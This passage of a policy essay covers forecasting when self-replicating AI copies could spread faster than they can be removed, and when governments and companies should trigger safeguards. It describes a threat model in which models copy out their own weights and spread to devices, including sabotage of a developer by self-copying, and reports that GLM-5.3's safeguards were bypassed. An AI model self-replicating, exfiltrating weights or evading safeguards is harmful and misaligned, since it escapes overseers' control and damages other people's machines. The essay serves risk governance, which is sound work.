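Many of the most useful results remain secret. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its public chart of replication results by area doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't compare the results with the models' general capability scores. The institute has good reason to withhold details of dangerous tasks, and naming the open-weight models that replicate best might help someone choose one for an attack. But it could still publish the names of closed models, the number of runs and refusals, and the success rate at each step. That would be enough for outsiders to test a forecast without learning how to carry out the tasks.

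## Using a forecast to time action

Safety measures take time to put in place. If a measure takes a year and a government waits to decide on it until copies begin to outpace removal, the copies have a year to spread before the measure helps. A population that doubled every week could use up its supply of machines well before then. The government therefore has to decide earlier, when it has only an estimate of how likely copies are to outpace removal.

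### The cost-loss rule

One way to choose the moment is to compare starting a measure today with starting it in a month. A start today puts the measure into force a month earlier. The government pays for the extra month whatever happens, but the month prevents damage only if AI systems have crossed the spread threshold by the time the measure takes effect. Starting today is worthwhile if

p > (cost of the measure per month) / (loss it avoids per month),

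where p is the chance that the crossing comes within the lead time. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and apply it to decisions such as whether to grit the roads when ice is possible.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government is considering a programme to make manufacturers fix the security flaws that AI copies would exploit in household devices. The programme takes 12 months to set up and then costs $50 million a month. If copies spread faster than they could be removed, they would do $500 million of damage a month, and the programme would prevent 80% of it, or $400 million. The government should start as soon as the chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months exceeds 50/400, or 12.5%.

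Suppose forecasters put the chance of a crossing at 10% within 12 months, 25% within 18 months and 50% within two years. Interpolating between these figures, the chance reaches 12.5% at about 13 months, so the programme should be ready by then and the government has a month left to decide. If it aimed to be ready on the median date, two years away, it would start eleven months later than that. The table gives the latest start for other lead times, with the same monthly cost and benefit:

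| Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | in about 12½ months |
| 3 months | in 10 months |
| 12 months | in 1 month |
| 18 months | 5 months ago |

The chance at which the government should act depends on the size of the loss. If the programme prevented $4 billion of damage a month, the government should act once the chance of a crossing reached 1.25%, and forecasters can rarely estimate such small chances well. A company that would bear only 5% of $400 million in damage would spend $50 million to save itself $20 million, so acting would never be in its own interest, even if the crossing were certain. This is an argument for letting somebody other than the developer set the trigger.

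The rule leaves out what a government might learn by waiting. If an important test result is due next month and the programme would be expensive to cancel, a short delay can be sensible. The rule also assumes that a late measure still helps, but withholding a model's weights prevents nothing once somebody has published them.

### Notice and lead time

In October 2026, Anthropic forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of the year, which gave 80 days' notice. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If Congress had passed the draft on the day of the forecast, most measures would have started in April 2028, more than 15 months after the end of 2026. A small model that passes a simplified test may still be well short of the spread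 threshold, so the notice before that threshold could be longer. But Zhou and Freeman think small replicators may be possible soon afterwards, so legislators can't count on another year.

Measures differ in speed, and also in whether they still work once a dangerous model's weights are public:

| Measure | Usual lead time | Use against a model whose weights are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a release | Days | None |
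| Safeguards on a company's own service | Days to adjust, months to develop | None |
| Incident reporting | Days, once the rules exist | Earlier detection and removal |
| Patching and network defence | Hours to months | Lowers R |
| Law | 18 months to several years | Mainly through stronger defences |
| International agreement | Several years | Mainly through stronger defences |

A company can make release decisions quickly because it can make them alone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

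New safeguards take longer, and their lead times need forecasting too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set itself a goal in February 2026 of developing an internal method for testing its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to find at least as many ways around them as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such finds. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027, warning that progress on a research problem is hard to predict, and finished on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half.

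Laws take years to pass and apply. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Treaties can take even longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of negotiation, and entered into force in April 1997. Preparing a proposal also takes time. In a roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, nearly three months later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

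The slowest measures therefore have to start when the evidence is weakest. Legislators could ease this problem by doing the cheap parts now, such as passing the rules, choosing the tests and hiring the inspectors, and having the expensive obligations take effect only when a trigger is met. The lead time left after the trigger might then be weeks. In the example above, if preparation cost $2 million a month and made the full benefit possible, it would be worth starting at a chance of only 0.5%.

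### What European law requires

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but imposes no duty of its own.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists self-replication among the capabilities that signatories should consider when they look for systemic risks, but it sets no success rate at which they must act. Signatories choose their own risk levels. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached, and they can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

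This is close to a legal requirement to forecast, but it covers only the signatory's own models, so no signatory has to estimate when someone else's small open-weight model will be able to spread.

The code also gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including one in which the model copies out its own weights. A report can shorten the time that later copies survive, though it can't prevent the first copy.

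US states have focused on transparency. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). A developer's own policy therefore still largely determines whether an AI's ability to self-replicate triggers any action.

### How replication lost its place in company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. In October 2024 the company changed the trigger to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but ASL-3 would no longer apply automatically.

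The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3. That conclusion is defensible, because a model can copy itself in a test long before R exceeds 1. But Anthropic removed the automatic consequence when it could have raised the threshold to a level closer to real spread.

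To give advance notice, the 2023 policy also called for warning tests that left a sixfold margin of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to provide this margin, because its techniques couldn't give confident predictions. It relied on rough predictions instead, and wrote that quantitative ones might become necessary in future.

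Such a margin also lasts less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months (ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years). If progress is twice as fast, with 81-fold growth a year, the same margin lasts less than five months.

In a forum thread, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter considered whether the company had moved the threshold once its models got near it. Anthropic's warning line for autonomy was success on at least half of five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. As in RepliBench, one success in ten tries counted as a pass. The commenter concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy, because it had never equated the warning line with the threshold. Either the warning test was poor, or Anthropic had changed its mind about what the tasks showed.

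Version 3.0, from February 2026, left replication out of the capability thresholds. Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite, but none is specific to replication. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the results no longer showed that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Slower studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards.

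Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, according to the company's policy page. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model that tried to sabotage its developer by copying itself might fall under the threshold for misaligned systems, but the ability to replicate does not meet any threshold by itself.

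OpenAI made a similar change. Its first framework, in 2023, tracked "model autonomy", which included replication, and OpenAI promised to forecast risks to plan ahead. In April 2025 it moved replication to a new group of "research categories". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement among the tracked categories.

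Replication meets more of these criteria now than it did then. RepliBench came out in the same month as OpenAI's new framework, and Palisade has since published success rates for each step, so it is hard to argue that the ability can't be measured. Spread to thousands of other people's machines would also be hard to reverse. Severity is still open to dispute, because it depends on R and on what the copies do.

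Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company dropped this threshold in the February 2025 version and did not restore it in the September 2025 version. It still sets an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests, low enough to show when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

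So all three companies stopped treating replication as a separate trigger while success rates in tests were rising. Keeping the old thresholds would have solved only part of the problem, because a company's policy covers its own models, and the first AI to spread may well be a small open-weight model from another developer.

### A trigger based on expected progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a working example of a trigger based on a forecast. One way to reach it is with models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling.

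On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the two before it. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The research behind a model is finished before anyone can test it, so a company that waits for benchmark results may act months after an acceleration began.

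Even with the word "expect", the trigger may have come too late. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold by then, almost four months before the announcement. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards a later crossing.

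Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference would hardly matter under a rule based on the probability of crossing the threshold, since either figure would be a strong reason to start measures with long lead times.

Anthropic's filing does not give that probability, the expected acceleration or the dates, and it does not identify the future models. The company also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment. Outsiders know that Anthropic made a forecast, but they won't be able to check whether it was right.

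A trigger for replication could avoid this by specifying a test, a period and a probability. For example, a government could commit to act when independent forecasters see more than a 10% chance that an open-weight model below 30 billion parameters will, within six months, complete Anthropic's eight-device test while running entirely on the captured devices. Everyone could then see whether the forecast had passed 10% and, six months later, whether such a model had appeared.

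A trigger also needs consequences. Once Anthropic's threshold is reached, the company must plan more monitoring, security research and alignment tests, and get outside review of its risk reports. The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Techkoll's Swedish news report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) describes objections from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to the company's race towards AI that can build itself.

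The pause in general releases came 20 days after the filing. Anthropic's chief executive announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes principles for legislation. He argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company that finds a danger in a closed model can restrict it the same day, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Before releasing the weights, the developer therefore has to consider what people might do with the model over the following years, including giving it a better harness.

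GLM-5.3 shows how short this period can be. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested it in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. The model has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but it is still far too large to run on a television box.

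Detailed outside assessments of GLM-5.3 came too late to affect its release. CAISI published one on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published its assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. In its tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models.

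*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports a comparison by Fasano and colleagues of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic interprets this as the crossing of a threshold. But if each model had one try per task, GLM-5.3's four successes against GLM-5.2's none are weak evidence of a jump, because a gap that large in GLM-5.3's favour would occur by chance about one time in sixteen if the two models were equally good.

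Other tests support the same conclusion. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test of finding flaws in open-source code, code the model remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so scores on familiar software may overstate the model's ability on other targets.

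The arrival of an open-weight model at this level was roughly predictable, but it came early. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of six to ten months for 2025. Adding that gap to the April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview would have predicted a match between October 2026 and February 2027, but GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August 2026. The newer gap of four to seven months would have predicted August to November. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so general ability can lag by a similar amount.

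Open-weight models therefore gain an ability perhaps four to seven months after it appears in a closed model. Anthropic used the time after Mythos Preview to give selected defenders access, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A government that needs 18 months to act has to start about a year before any model has the ability, so it has to rely on a forecast.

Restricting open models would also have drawbacks, because researchers and businesses can run and modify them without depending on a large company. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. A writer for Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should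 focus on securing networks.

That argument is strong for models already in circulation, because only defensive measures still work against them. It is weaker for future models, because even a short delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that closed models have found. But two weeks is too short for most organisations to find weaknesses, write patches and install them.

### Can such triggers be trusted?

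A government that follows the cost-loss rule will raise many false alarms. If it acts at a 12.5% chance, AI will not cross the threshold within the lead time in seven cases out of eight. Each decision to act may be sensible, but people who see only the false alarms may stop heeding its warnings.

GLM-5.3 has already prompted this objection. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, which he considers a weakness in the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). About a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Still, if no visible attack ever follows a warning, that should lower confidence in similar warnings.

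Forecasters can protect their credibility by publishing probabilities and ranges instead of single dates. One year without the event doesn't refute a 12.5% forecast, but a forecaster who gives that figure for forty unrelated questions should see about five of the events happen. Governments can also start with measures that are worth having anyway, such as faster patching, which would help against ordinary criminals even if no AI ever spread by itself.

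Companies can also move a threshold when they reach it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending version 3.0 of the policy, Holden Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones.

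A badly placed threshold should be corrected, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse if the change comes just as a model reaches the threshold. A notice period would help. If a weaker threshold applied only to models whose training began at least six months after the company published it, the company could correct mistakes but couldn't exempt the model it was about to release.

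Many of the forecasts come from parties with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models and warns about open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models. Such interests can bias a forecast in either direction, since a company may exaggerate the danger of a rival's model and play down the danger of its own. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from earlier in 2026, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. By contrast, CAISI's finding on GLM-5.3 broadly supported Anthropic's warning about that model.

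Independent forecasters would need the same access as METR, preferably with fewer redactions. They could be chosen using rules like Anthropic's for outside reviewers of its risk reports, who must have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and a reputation that depends on candour. CAISI and AISI already hold unpublished test results, so they could commission forecasts from people who meet these conditions and publish the probabilities without revealing how any model did the tasks.
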